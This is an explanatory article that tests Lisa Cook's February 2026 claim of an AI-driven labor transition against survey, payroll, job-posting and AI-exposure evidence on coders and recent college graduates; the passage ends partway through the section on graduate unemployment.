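# The labor-market evidence behind Lisa Cook's February 2026 statement that an AI transition has begun

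## What Cook said and how the labor market is measured

On February 24, 2026, Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said there was evidence that an AI-driven transition in the US labor market had begun. She pointed to coders and recent college graduates. Cook votes on the committee that sets the US central bank's interest rates. Congress has given the Federal Reserve two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, and job losses from AI would bear on the first. Economists had been looking for AI's effects on jobs since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought generative AI to a mass audience, but they disagreed about what they had found.

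### The February 24 speech

Cook gave her *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook 2026) at the National Association for Business Economics' *42nd Annual NABE Economic Policy Conference* in Washington. She was mostly hopeful. She argued that AI could speed up the production of ideas and would create occupations nobody can yet picture, much as 60 percent of today's occupations did not exist in 1940. She also thought the country was approaching "the most significant reorganization of work in generations." Her evidence that this reorganization had started is in one five-sentence paragraph, which mixes different kinds of claims.

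Cook said that demand for labor had declined in certain occupations, "most notably for coders, a field where AI has made significant strides." She suggested a link between the decline and progress in AI but did not state one. "Coders" is not an official category. The government's list of occupations has a narrow entry for computer programmers and a separate one for software developers. Her remark makes most sense if "coders" means workers in any occupation where programming is an important skill, including software developers.

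Cook linked AI even more loosely to unemployment among recent graduates. She said their unemployment rate had risen over the last few years "at a time when" some employers were using AI for tasks that entry-level workers used to do, but she did not say that AI caused the rise. She also did not mention difficulty in finding entry-level jobs, although The Standard reported that she did. She gave no age range, but researchers usually define recent graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree.

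But Cook also noted that overall unemployment was "still at a low 4.3 percent" and that measures of layoffs remained subdued. She concluded that the transition had begun, that it was too soon to see it in national totals, and that nobody yet knew its course or intensity.

Each of these statements is cautious on its own. But Cook opens the paragraph by presenting the difficulties of coders and graduates as evidence of an AI transition, which implies a causal claim. Those difficulties are evidence of a transition only if AI contributed to them, and she did not argue that it did.

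She did not cite a source for it either. The speech's eight footnotes cover such things as romance novels written with AI, the Federal Reserve's own uses of the technology and the economist Paul Romer's theory of growth. None supports the claim about coders or the claim about graduates. Anyone who wants to check those claims has to gather evidence from the public record, which does not identify the data Cook had in mind.

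The cause of the graduates' unemployment matters for interest rates. When unemployment rises because demand is weak, a central bank can cut rates and expect some of the jobs to come back. Cook warned that unemployment could also rise during a productivity boom, as AI reorganizes work, and that rate cuts might not reduce that unemployment without adding to inflation.

### What she had said before

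Twenty days earlier, Cook (2026) had discussed youth unemployment without linking it to AI. In *Economic Outlook*, a February 4 speech at the Economic Club of Miami, she said that youth and Black unemployment had risen since the previous spring. She called both rates more cyclical than the overall rate, meaning that they swing more with the economy, and discussed them together with rising loan delinquencies as signs of a "two speed" economy. She discussed AI elsewhere in the speech, mainly to forecast that it may destroy jobs before it creates them, so unemployment might rise for a while. The overall rate was 4.4 percent in December, the latest month she had data for, and layoffs were low.

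The two speeches don't contradict each other outright. Youth unemployment, as Cook has used the term, covers people aged 16 to 24, most of whom have no degree, so it can rise for reasons largely unrelated to graduates. But Cook attributed a rise in joblessness among young people to the business cycle in one speech and included a similar rise in a paragraph of evidence about AI in the other, without explaining the difference.

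A footnote in the February 24 speech cites a talk Cook gave in July 2025 at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a network of academic economists. In that talk, *AI*, Cook (2025) said that "a certain set of jobs may be replaced" and that new kinds of work were also appearing. She gave no figures on coders or graduates, and the passage on jobs was about the future.

In November 2025, Cook delivered *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (Cook, 2025) at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. She reported the same rise in youth and Black unemployment as she later did in Miami, and also interpreted it as cyclical. In the discussion afterwards, she described herself as very attentive to the potential for AI to have "large and negative labor market consequences" (Brookings Institution, *Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2025). But she said that announced layoffs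 had to show up in the data before they counted, and that an employer who threatened to dismiss workers for not learning AI tools might only be trying to get them to adopt the tools. This standard is sensible, and it is fair to apply it to her own claims three months later.

Cook gave her fullest account of how AI might affect coders in a 2024 speech to students at Ohio State University, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for America's Workers?* (Cook, 2024). She noted that unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds had risen by more than a percentage point in a year and that some recent graduates were having unexpected trouble finding suitable jobs, which she attributed to a cooling labor market. She declined to predict whether AI would increase or reduce the number of programming jobs. AI makes software cheaper to produce, which increases demand for it, so the effect on jobs depends on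 whether demand grows enough to offset the labor saved on each piece of software.

A little algebra makes her argument exact. Suppose AI cuts the hours a software project takes to a fraction $k$ of what they were, and the price falls in proportion. If demand for projects has a constant price elasticity $\varepsilon$, the number of projects grows by a factor of $k^{-\varepsilon}$, and total hours of programming change by

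$$k \times k^{-\varepsilon} = k^{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Cook cited a randomized trial in which AI assistants halved the time programmers needed for a small project, which corresponds to $k = 1/2$. Programming hours then rise by about 41 percent if the elasticity is 1.5 and fall by about 29 percent if it is 0.5. Because the same productivity gain can expand or shrink the occupation, establishing that demand for coders has fallen requires data on their jobs, not just evidence that AI is good at coding.

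### Who counts as unemployed

The official unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It classifies everyone aged 16 and over who is not in an institution or the armed forces as employed, unemployed, or not in the labor force. People count as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work, and had actively looked for a job in the previous four weeks, for example by sending in an application. Reading job ads alone does not count as an active search, but people waiting for recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they haven't searched. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

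Under these rules, anyone who does a single hour of paid work in the week counts as employed, including a computer science graduate who works in a coffee shop while hoping for a developer's job. People without jobs who stop looking for one are left out of the calculation. If 90 out of 100 graduates work, 5 are searching, and 5 are in graduate school and not looking, the unemployment rate is 5 out of 95, or 5.3 percent. If three of the searchers then stop looking and enroll in graduate school, the rate falls to 2 out of 92, or 2.2 percent, even though no more graduates have found work.

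The Bureau of Labor Statistics also classifies unemployed people by their last job. A laid-off developer therefore counts as an unemployed developer, but a graduate who has never worked is a "new entrant" with no occupation. So the unemployment rate for coders leaves out people who trained to be coders but never had a coding job.

Layoff figures also miss graduates looking for their first job. One common gauge of layoffs is the number of people who file for unemployment benefits, and Cook noted in Miami that new applications had held steady for several years. But first-time job seekers have not yet earned any right to benefits, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* explains, and in the decade before 2015 only about a third of the unemployed received regular benefits. A firm that keeps all its staff but stops hiring juniors generates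 no layoffs and no claims. Economists therefore use two rates: the separation rate, which is the share of employed people who leave or lose their job in a given month, and the job-finding rate, which is the share of unemployed people who move into one. Low layoffs are evidence about the separation rate, and graduates can still have a bad year when layoffs are low.

### Surveys, payrolls and job ads

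The CPS is useful because it covers people with and without jobs and interviews the same people in successive months, so researchers can track moves between work, unemployment and study. But few respondents remain once researchers narrow the sample to, say, 22- to 25-year-olds in programming jobs, so the monthly figures for such groups fluctuate. In a study of jobs exposed to AI, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, estimated that it could detect a difference of about one percentage point between the unemployment rates of more and less exposed workers, but not a much smaller one. Anthropic also cautions that surveys may measure moves between jobs less reliably.

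Payroll records come from employers. Companies such as ADP run payrolls for many of them, and their records show who holds which job each month. They cover enough people to follow a narrow age group within an occupation, but they don't show what happens to people who leave. Someone who drops out of the records may be unemployed, back at school, or working for a firm that uses a different payroll company. A payroll company's clients also may not be representative of employers in general. According to the Brookings Institution transcript, Cook called the official statistics "extremely important" partly because many private data sets, including ADP's, use them as a benchmark.

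Job counts depend on the supply of workers as well as demand for them, a difficulty Cook raised in November 2025. Job growth had slowed sharply over the summer, and she attributed most of the slowdown to slower population growth, which resulted from immigration policy, rather than to weaker demand for workers. The same caution applies to a single occupation. Her claim about coders concerns demand, but the number of employed coders can also fall because fewer people can or want to do the work, even if employers want to hire as many as before.

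Job postings measure demand for workers more directly, because employers post them when they want to hire. They also change early. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when official figures were missing, Cook used ads on Indeed as a sign that hiring was slowing. But postings don't show whether anyone was hired, who got the job or how old they were. Job titles also change, so a fall in ads for "programmers" could partly reflect a change of label. Anthropic points out that more openings in a related role may make up for a drop in postings for one exposed to AI.

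Job postings are the most direct evidence on Cook's first claim, and payroll records are the most precise check on it. Her second claim requires the CPS, because no other source here counts graduates who are looking for work.

### Scoring an occupation's exposure to AI

None of these data sets records whether AI contributed to a lost job or an unfilled vacancy. Researchers therefore give each occupation an AI exposure score and test whether high-scoring occupations have fared worse. They build the scores in two ways, both starting from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that breaks occupations down into thousands of tasks.

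One method is to judge each task. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, most of them at OpenAI, asked of every task whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. If the model could do so by itself, the task got the label E1. If it would need extra software built around the model, the label was E2. Everything else was E0. Human raters and the model GPT-4 both did the labeling. The score that later studies have mostly borrowed, $\beta$, counts the second kind of task at half weight:

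$$\beta = \text{share of E1} + 0.5 \times \text{share of E2}.$$

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of them E1 and four E2, scores 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. By this measure, about 80 percent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations with more than half exposed.

The exposure ratings are less precise than their decimals suggest. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on about two thirds of them. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of jobs, and they mostly labeled general activities without knowing which occupation each belonged to. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier, who handles cash and patrons in person, and an online merchant who sends a confirmation email. Barbers received fairly high exposure ratings. The labels also date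 from early 2023, and Anthropic (2026) describes models that now work on their own for hours at a time. Most important for Cook's argument, Eloundou and colleagues state that exposure does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them.

The alternative is to count what people do with AI. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which launched the Anthropic Economic Index, used Claude to sort one million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 by the O*NET task each most resembled. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of the conversations, though these occupations make up only about 4 percent of US employment. People worked with Claude in 57 percent of interactions, going back and forth or learning something, and handed the task over in the other 43 percent.

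Researchers can't tell from these conversations who is asking. Handa and colleagues point out that a conversation about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone on a diet. Plenty of the coding must likewise come from students and hobbyists. The sample also covered only one company's product, left out business customers, and didn't show what people did with the answers. The method has since had to change, because much of Claude's work now consists of long tasks that it carries out with little supervision. Anthropic concedes in its June 2026 edition that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

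In its later study, Anthropic combined the two methods into a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Observed scores are much lower than theoretical ones. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, while Claude's observed use covered 33 percent. Eloundou and colleagues rate authorizing drug refills at a pharmacy as fully exposed, for example, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it.

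The choice of exposure score can change a result. Anthropic found that occupations with higher observed exposure have somewhat weaker official growth forecasts, but the relationship disappears with the purely theoretical score. The choice matters less for coders, because programming ranks near the top on both scores. Exposure scores apply to occupations, so a graduate who has never held a job has no score. Neither kind of score measures whether a particular employer has adopted AI, which requires separate data.

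### Why the comparisons start in November 2022

With scores in hand, a typical study ranks occupations from least to most exposed, often in five equal groups called quintiles, and compares how the groups changed after some date. If $Y$ is an outcome such as the unemployment rate, the quantity of interest is

$$(Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{exposed}} - Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{exposed}}) - (Y^{\text{after}}_{\text{other}} - Y^{\text{before}}_{\text{other}}).$$

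If unemployment rises from 2 to 3 percent in exposed jobs and from 4 to 5 percent in the others, the difference between the two increases is zero, so the comparison removes the effect of whatever raised both equally. It does not remove the effect of a shock that hits exposed jobs harder for some reason other than AI.

Studies nearly always use the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the dividing date. It is convenient because the release was sudden and public, and few people outside technical jobs had used a language model before then. Anthropic, for instance, describes exposed and unexposed workers as they were from August to October 2022, the three months before the release.

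The release is less convincing as a date for the start of effects on jobs. Organizations take time to train staff and learn what a new tool is good for, as Cook stressed in July 2025, so a drop in hiring that begins within weeks of the release is, if anything, too early to attribute to AI.

Late 2022 was also an unusual baseline. Cook said in 2024 that there were 20 job openings for every 10 unemployed people by mid-2022, up from 12 just before the pandemic, and that unemployment fell to 3.4 percent in early 2023, its lowest in 60 years. High interest rates then reduced demand for workers. Almost any group looks worse off today than it did at that peak, so it is hard to judge AI's effect on coders or graduates from a before-and-after figure without knowing how other workers fared over the same period.

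## Whether demand for coders has fallen

Official job counts show that the number of computer programmers fell between 2022 and 2025, the latest full year when Cook spoke, while the number of software developers rose. Job ads for software work were far below their 2022 peak but had been recovering for about a year. In the most thorough study of the question, published 24 days after the speech, two Federal Reserve economists found that employment of coders was still growing, but much more slowly than before.

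### Programmers and software developers

The CPS provides yearly employment estimates for several hundred occupations. The 2022 figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*. The 2025 figures are the labor force minus the unemployed, from the bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

| Occupation | Employed, 2022 | Employed, 2025 | Change |
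|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 457,000 | 381,000 | −16.6% |
| Software developers | 2,085,000 | 2,254,000 | +8.1% |
| Both together | 2,542,000 | 2,635,000 | +3.7% |
| Web developers | 79,000 | 66,000 | −16.5% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 217,000 | 154,000 | −29.0% |
| All occupations | 158,291,000 | 163,493,000 | +3.3% |

Over three years, the combined number of computer programmers and software developers grew about as fast as total employment. The number of programmers fell by one-sixth, but there are about six developers for every programmer, and the number of developers grew more than twice as fast as total employment.

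The two titles also overlap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in its occupational handbook that some programmers become software developers as they gain experience. Some of the people no longer counted as programmers may therefore be doing similar work under another title, so the combined count is a better guide to the number of coders than either count alone.

The decline in programmers also began long before ChatGPT. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's public data library, shows 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, 492,000 in 2003 and 352,000 in 2025. The count fell by about 2.3 percent a year from 2021 to 2025, almost the same as the 2.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2022. The recent decline looks much steeper when measured from 2022, at about 5.9 percent a year, because the count had jumped by 35,000 that year.

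All these counts are rough. The government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the 2025 averages are not strictly comparable with those of other years. The counts for smaller occupations rest on few respondents. Even the number of software developers is uncertain. In May 2022, the Bureau estimated 1.53 million from a separate survey of employers, about a quarter fewer than the household survey's average for that year.

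In 2025, unemployment averaged 3.3 percent among software developers and 2.2 percent among programmers, below the national average of 4.3 percent. The occupational rates leave out graduates who have never had a coding job, so they are weak evidence about hiring.

### Ads for software jobs

Demand for software workers boomed during the pandemic and then fell sharply. The decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In late July of that year, Indeed Hiring Lab (2022), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found software postings still 96.4 percent above their pre-pandemic level but already falling. Postings of all kinds in tech hubs such as San Francisco and Seattle had dropped 8.4 percent in four weeks, compared with 0.6 percent elsewhere.

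*Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (The Pragmatic Engineer, 2025) reports that software job postings in February 2025 were 34 percent lower than five years earlier. Marketing postings were down 19 percent, while postings for all jobs were up 10 percent. No other field had such a large boom and bust.

Software job postings had stopped falling by the time Cook spoke. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index set to 100 on February 1, 2020, stood at 70.9 on the day of the speech, up from 66.0 on February 7, 2025. The index was still falling in early February 2025, so its rise from late that month was larger, at roughly 12 percent. By contrast, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported that total postings fell 5.9 percent in the year to January 23, 2026.

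Demand for coders, as measured by job ads, was lower than in 2020 and 2022 but higher than a year earlier. Cook did not say which period she meant. The size of the fall from the peak is approximate because Indeed changed its seasonal adjustment in December 2022 and revised the earlier figures.

### Defining coders by skill

In *AI and Coder Employment*, published on March 20, 2026, Leland Crane and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether coders' job growth changed after the release of ChatGPT. They thank participants in an internal Board seminar in their acknowledgments, so colleagues had heard about the work before publication, but nothing in Cook's speech indicates that she relied on it. The paper carries the usual notice that it represents their views and not the Board's.

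Crane and Soto define coders by a skill, so they don't have to choose between job titles. O*NET rates how important computer programming is to each occupation on a scale from 1 to 5. Computer programmers score 4.75 and mechanical engineers about 2.5. Crane and Soto match these ratings to the occupations in the CPS and count every occupation above 2.76 as coding. The cutoff is partly a judgment call, because they wanted to exclude computer and information systems managers, who score 2.75.

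Ten occupations qualify, and together they accounted for about 5.8 million jobs, or 3.7 percent of US employment, in 2022. The two largest are software developers and a combined category of computer scientists and web developers. The list is broader than the everyday meaning of "coder", since it also includes database administrators, statistical assistants and a residual group of physical scientists nearly as large as the group of computer programmers.

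O*NET has no programming score for software developers. Crane and Soto estimated one from the occupation's listed tasks, which emphasize planning and meeting clients, and got 2.28, too low to qualify. They then looked at how people in a 2018 Census survey had described their own duties. Many developers wrote things like "write code". A text classifier labeled 28 percent of developers' descriptions as programming, compared with 73 percent for programmers, even though Crane and Soto had told it not to treat "developing software" as coding. That share put developers near the top of all occupations, and Crane and Soto assigned them a score of 4 by hand.

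The jobs counted here as coding jobs are highly exposed to AI. The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and of Handa and colleagues often disagree, and only about half of the employment in the most exposed fifth on one score is also in the most exposed fifth on the other. But both scores place more than 98 percent of coder employment in the most exposed fifth.

### The break in the trend

Crane and Soto track coder employment monthly from January 2015 to January 2026, after correcting for a flaw in the CPS. Since the pandemic, total employment has grown more slowly in the CPS than in the employer survey. Between March 2023 and March 2024, for instance, it grew 0.3 percent in the CPS and 1.2 percent in the employer survey. Without a correction, growth in many occupations would falsely appear to slow. Crane and Soto therefore take only the coders' share of employment from the CPS and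 multiply it by the employer survey's total.

They then fit two straight lines to the logarithm of coder employment, one before November 2022 and one after:

$$\ln e_t = \alpha + \beta_1 D_t + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 D_t t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $e_t$ is the number of employed coders in month $t$, and $D_t$ is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. The constant $\alpha$ sets the starting level. The coefficient $\beta_1$ measures any jump or drop in employment at ChatGPT's release, $\beta_2$ is the growth rate before it, and $\beta_3$ is the change in the growth rate afterwards, so growth after ChatGPT is $\beta_2 + \beta_3$. The error term $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the fitted lines don't explain, much of it sampling noise. Because the equation models the logarithm of employment, the slopes convert directly into growth rates, shown here in percent a year.

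| | Growth before | Change after ChatGPT | Growth after | Change with industry control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9 | −3.9 | 1.0 | −3.2 |
| Coder-intensive industries | 6.1 | −6.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Other industries | 3.9 | −2.0 | 1.9 | −3.0 |

Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year, while total private employment grew by 1.3 percent. Afterwards, coder growth fell to about 1 percent. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff, coder employment was flat.

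The slowdown is almost identical when Crane and Soto drop January 2020 to June 2021, the strangest months of the pandemic. They also leave out 2022 and 2023 in another test, because employers had access to AI coding tools before ChatGPT and may have taken a while to react to it. Growth then slows by 3.3 points instead of 3.9.

### Separating coders from their industries

A break in late 2022 is not enough to show that AI caused it, because tech companies also faced higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom that year. Those troubles could have led software firms to cut all kinds of staff, including coders.

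Coders are concentrated enough for this to matter. About a third of them, 32.6 percent, work in computer systems design, an industry made up largely of contractors who build software for other companies. Coders are 45 percent of that industry's workforce. (Crane and Soto's introduction puts its share of all coders at about 40 percent, but their industry breakdown gives 32.6.)

Crane and Soto therefore estimate counterfactual employment, the number of coders there would have been if coders had simply kept pace with their colleagues in each industry. For each month they calculate

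$$z_t = \sum_i s_{i,t-1}\, g_{i,t},$$

where $s_{i,t-1}$ is the share of all coders who worked in industry $i$ the month before and $g_{i,t}$ is the growth of that industry's employment, leaving out the coders themselves. Chaining these growth rates together gives the counterfactual series $Z_t$. They then run the same trend-break regression on $\ln e_t - \ln Z_t$, the gap between actual and counterfactual employment.

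An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are 100 coders, 60 at software firms and 40 at banks. Over a year, employment of non-coders grows 2 percent at software firms and 1 percent at banks. Counterfactual growth is

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6 \text{ percent}.$$

Suppose the number of coders actually falls 2 percent at software firms and grows 1 percent at banks. Total coder employment changes by $0.6 \times (-2) + 0.4 \times 1 = -0.8$ percent. The difference from the counterfactual, −2.4 points, is the shock specific to coders.

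Now suppose software firms have a bad year and cut both coders and non-coders by 5 percent, while the banks increase their employment of both groups by 1 percent. Coder employment falls by 2.6 percent, which is worse than before. But the counterfactual also falls by 2.6 percent, so the estimated shock specific to coders is zero.

With this control, coder growth slowed by 3.2 points a year, give or take roughly 1.2 points. In coder-intensive industries, the control accounts for a good part of the slowdown, reducing it from 6.2 points to 3.6. In other industries, the control increases the slowdown. The number of coders there was still growing by 1.9 percent a year, but that growth slowed more relative to their colleagues' than the raw figures suggest.

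Crane and Soto also applied the method to the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI, where a language model should have made little difference. The change after ChatGPT was close to zero for these jobs in the main regression. When they left out 2022 and 2023, the change was negative and statistically significant, but at 1.0 point a year it was less than a quarter of the 4.4 points for coders in the same test.

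They also tested the method on census data from 1980 to 2012. In the results, textile sewing machine operators lost jobs mainly because their industry shrank, while telephone operators lost jobs because of something specific to their occupation. Cash machines took over much of bank tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat because lower branch costs and looser regulation led banks to open more branches. The method still shows a large negative shock to tellers despite their steady employment, because their numbers would have grown dramatically had they kept their share of bank staff.

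### How firm the estimate is

The estimate moves around when Crane and Soto change their choices.

| Version of the analysis, all industries | Slowdown after ChatGPT, points a year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.2 |
| Coder group a quarter smaller | 2.8 |
| Coder group a quarter larger | 1.9 (not significant) |
| Coder group half the size | 1.2 (weakly significant) |
| Coder group twice the size | 1.8 (weakly significant) |
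| Without software developers | 4.2 |
| Without computer systems design | 4.3 |
| Coders included in their industries' growth | 2.2 |
| Data only to the end of 2024 | 2.3 |

All of these versions show a slowdown, but the result weakens for the most coding-intensive jobs. Halving the group leaves roughly the programmers, software developers and some administrators, the people most readers would think of as coders. Their slowdown is only 1.2 points, and when Crane and Soto leave out 2022 and 2023, growth relative to the counterfactual speeds up by 1.7 points. Removing software developers makes the slowdown larger, which fits the official counts, where software developers did better than programmers and network administrators. Crane and Soto respond that they built their group to be large enough to measure and narrow enough to show an effect, so they did not expect the result to hold under every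 redefinition.

The counterfactual also seems to grow too fast. Comparing the regressions with and without the control shows that the counterfactual rose 5.8 percent a year before ChatGPT and 5.2 percent a year afterwards. Coders' industries can't have grown that quickly. In the employer survey, total private employment grew only 0.8 percent a year after ChatGPT, and employment in the coder-intensive industries, which employ nearly half of all coders, fell 1 percent a year.

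Sampling noise is a likely cause of coders' lag behind the counterfactual before ChatGPT. Suppose one industry's estimated employment goes from 100 to 110 and back to 100, while another's goes from 110 to 100 and back to 110. Both end where they started, but their growth rates average almost +0.5 percent in each month, and chaining those averages creates growth that never happened. When Crane and Soto merge more of the small industries, which reduces noise, the lag falls from 1 percent a year to zero.

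If this drift was constant, it cancels out of the comparison between the two periods, and the estimate of about 3 points may still hold. But the control may miss some of the industry slump. It accounts for 2.7 points of the slowdown in coder-intensive industries, while in the employer survey, total employment in a similar group of industries went from growing 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic to shrinking 1 percent a year, a swing of nearly 5 points. If the control is too weak, part of the apparent shock to coders is a shock to the companies that employ them.

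The timing is also ambiguous. On Crane and Soto's chart, the gap between coders and the counterfactual widens markedly only in mid-2024. An effect of AI could plausibly take that long to appear, since few firms would have changed their hiring plans as soon as ChatGPT came out. But a statistical test for breaks, with no date specified in advance, finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, was already available then, but Crane and Soto doubt it was the cause. They suspect the test is merging the end of the pandemic disruption with a later break.

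The industry control also can't rule out another shock that hit coders specifically. The main candidate is a tax change that raised the cost of software development in 2022. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown outside the coder-intensive industries, where the change probably mattered less, and they treat this as some evidence against the tax explanation.

### Whether demand "declined"

Crane and Soto calculate that a slowdown of about 3 points a year left roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs after three years than there would have been otherwise. They do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have taken those jobs found other work, some of it good. Some may be coding under another title, because AI can move coding tasks into management and other occupations. Crane and Soto also leave out any jobs that AI creates by making the economy more productive.

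Programmer employment kept rising, but after the adjustment its annual growth was about three percentage points lower than it would have been. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* wrongly stated that employment was still falling by about three percentage points a year after the adjustment. The headline also understated the slowdown, since growth fell by four fifths, from about 4.9 percent a year to about 1 percent.

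Cook's word "declined" has a similar problem, because the number of coders was still growing slightly faster than total private employment. Coder employment had declined only relative to its own earlier trend and to employment among coders' colleagues. Job ads are the best evidence for her wording, since they had fallen far below both their peak and their pre-pandemic level, but by February 2026 they had been rising for a year.

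To economists, demand for coders is the number that employers would hire at a given wage. It could have fallen while employment rose if many more people had wanted to code and had accepted lower pay. But Crane and Soto find no break in coders' average wages in 2022, and Indeed Hiring Lab found that wages in software ads were 2.1 percent higher in December 2025 than a year earlier. Wages are imperfect evidence, because average pay rises when firms hire fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise. Still, wages and rising employment together suggest that demand for coders kept growing, but much more slowly than before. Cook's claim would have been better supported if she had said that demand for coders had weakened.

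### Why cheaper software could mean more coders

Even if AI clearly affects coders, the effect need not be negative. Crane and Soto describe coding assistants as complements to coders, meaning the tools make each coder more productive. Like Cook in 2024, they reason that the effect on jobs depends on how much companies increase their software orders when software gets cheaper.

In the algebra behind Cook's argument, programming hours change by a factor of $k^{1-\varepsilon}$, where $k$ is the fraction of the original hours that each project still needs and $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand. When growth is 3 percentage points a year slower for three years, employment ends up about 9 percent lower than it would have been. Assuming, only for illustration, that AI caused this whole shortfall, the elasticity would have to be about 0.6 if AI cut the hours per project by 20 percent,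 or about 0.9 if it halved them. With any elasticity above 1, AI would have added coding jobs.

Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run, because companies need time to think of new uses for cheap software and to build new products. AI could therefore reduce employment at first and increase it later. Their industry control would miss some of that later gain. If cheap software makes software companies expand, the control counts the expansion as industry growth rather than an effect of AI on coders, just as it did with banks and tellers.

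AI companies also hire coders, but too few to affect total demand much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together probably employed fewer than 15,000 people. Even six times that number, to allow for startups and the AI groups at other large companies, would be less than 2 percent of US coders.

Slower hiring may also reflect what firms expect AI to do rather than work it was already doing. Because hiring and firing are costly, a firm that expects AI to replace some coders soon may stop recruiting now. Crane and Soto can't tell such firms from ones that already need fewer coders. If the expectations prove wrong, hiring could recover quickly.

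### Software hiring after the speech

Software job ads kept rising after February 2026. FRED's index of these ads reached 72.1 on May 1. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, by June software postings had risen almost 15 percent since late February 2025, while total postings had fallen 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level.

The start of that recovery coincided with the launch of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for handing whole programming tasks to AI. The Indeed Hiring Lab found the timing striking but cautioned that it does not establish a cause. It found the same reversal in other occupations. Between May 2022 and May 2026, postings fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, but those occupations also recovered the most in the last year of that period. This counts against the idea that coding tools simply reduce demand for coders, since demand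 should then have weakened as the tools improved. It could mean that demand for software is elastic, or only that employers were reversing cuts that had gone too deep.

The recovery in software postings did little for beginners. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, with some overlap. This matches payroll records in which employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen relative to that of older ones.

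Even after the recovery, Poleg's *Software development job postings vs. all jobs*, which tracks Indeed's figures to August 14, 2026, describes demand for software workers as substantially weaker than demand in the wider job market. *State of the tech job market*, a November newsletter report by Rachitsky (2026), uses a database of openings at more than 9,000 tech companies worldwide. Growth in engineering openings at these companies had stalled, dropping from 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025 to 2.5 percent over the latest year, and there were fewer openings than in March. However, openings for tech recruiters were up nearly 300 percent since mid-2023, which may mean that companies were preparing to hire more engineers.

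Actual hiring was weaker than the ads suggest. Rachitsky also reports that US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, and that the number had fallen every year since its 2022 peak of 239,000. Rachitsky infers from more openings and fewer hires that good engineers have become harder to recruit. But the figure for openings is worldwide while the one for hires covers only the US, and companies can advertise jobs they are in no hurry to fill. Employment can still rise slowly with fewer hires if coders are also leaving their jobs less often. That does little harm to people who already have a coding job, but it leaves fewer jobs available to graduates looking for their first.

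## Why unemployment rose among recent graduates

Cook was right that unemployment among recent graduates had increased. The rate rose by two percentage points between March 2019 and March 2026. Studies that follow people from month to month in the Current Population Survey attribute the rise mainly to slower hiring, not layoffs. Graduates' job-finding rate began to fall around 2000, long before generative AI. Since 2023, however, finding work has become harder for people in occupations exposed to AI than for others.

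### The New York Fed's figures

The best-known figures on recent graduates come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, which uses the usual age range of 22 to 27. Poleg writes in *Graduate unemployment* that the figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS) and leave out anyone enrolled in school, and that the comparison group of all workers covers ages 16 to 65.

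Unemployment among graduates rose from 3.6 percent in March 2019 to 5.6 percent in March 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases, but many still work in jobs* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The rate was also 5.6 percent for the first quarter of 2026, when Cook spoke, compared with 4.2 percent for all workers, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today's Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. Graduates' unemployment then fell to 5.2 percent in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year.

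Unemployment has risen among recent graduates but fallen among young workers without a degree. The rate for those without a degree fell from 7.7 to 7.2 percent in the New York Fed's early-2026 update, as reported in JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year*. It is still higher than the graduates' rate, but graduates' position had worsened relative to both the workforce as a whole and people their own age.

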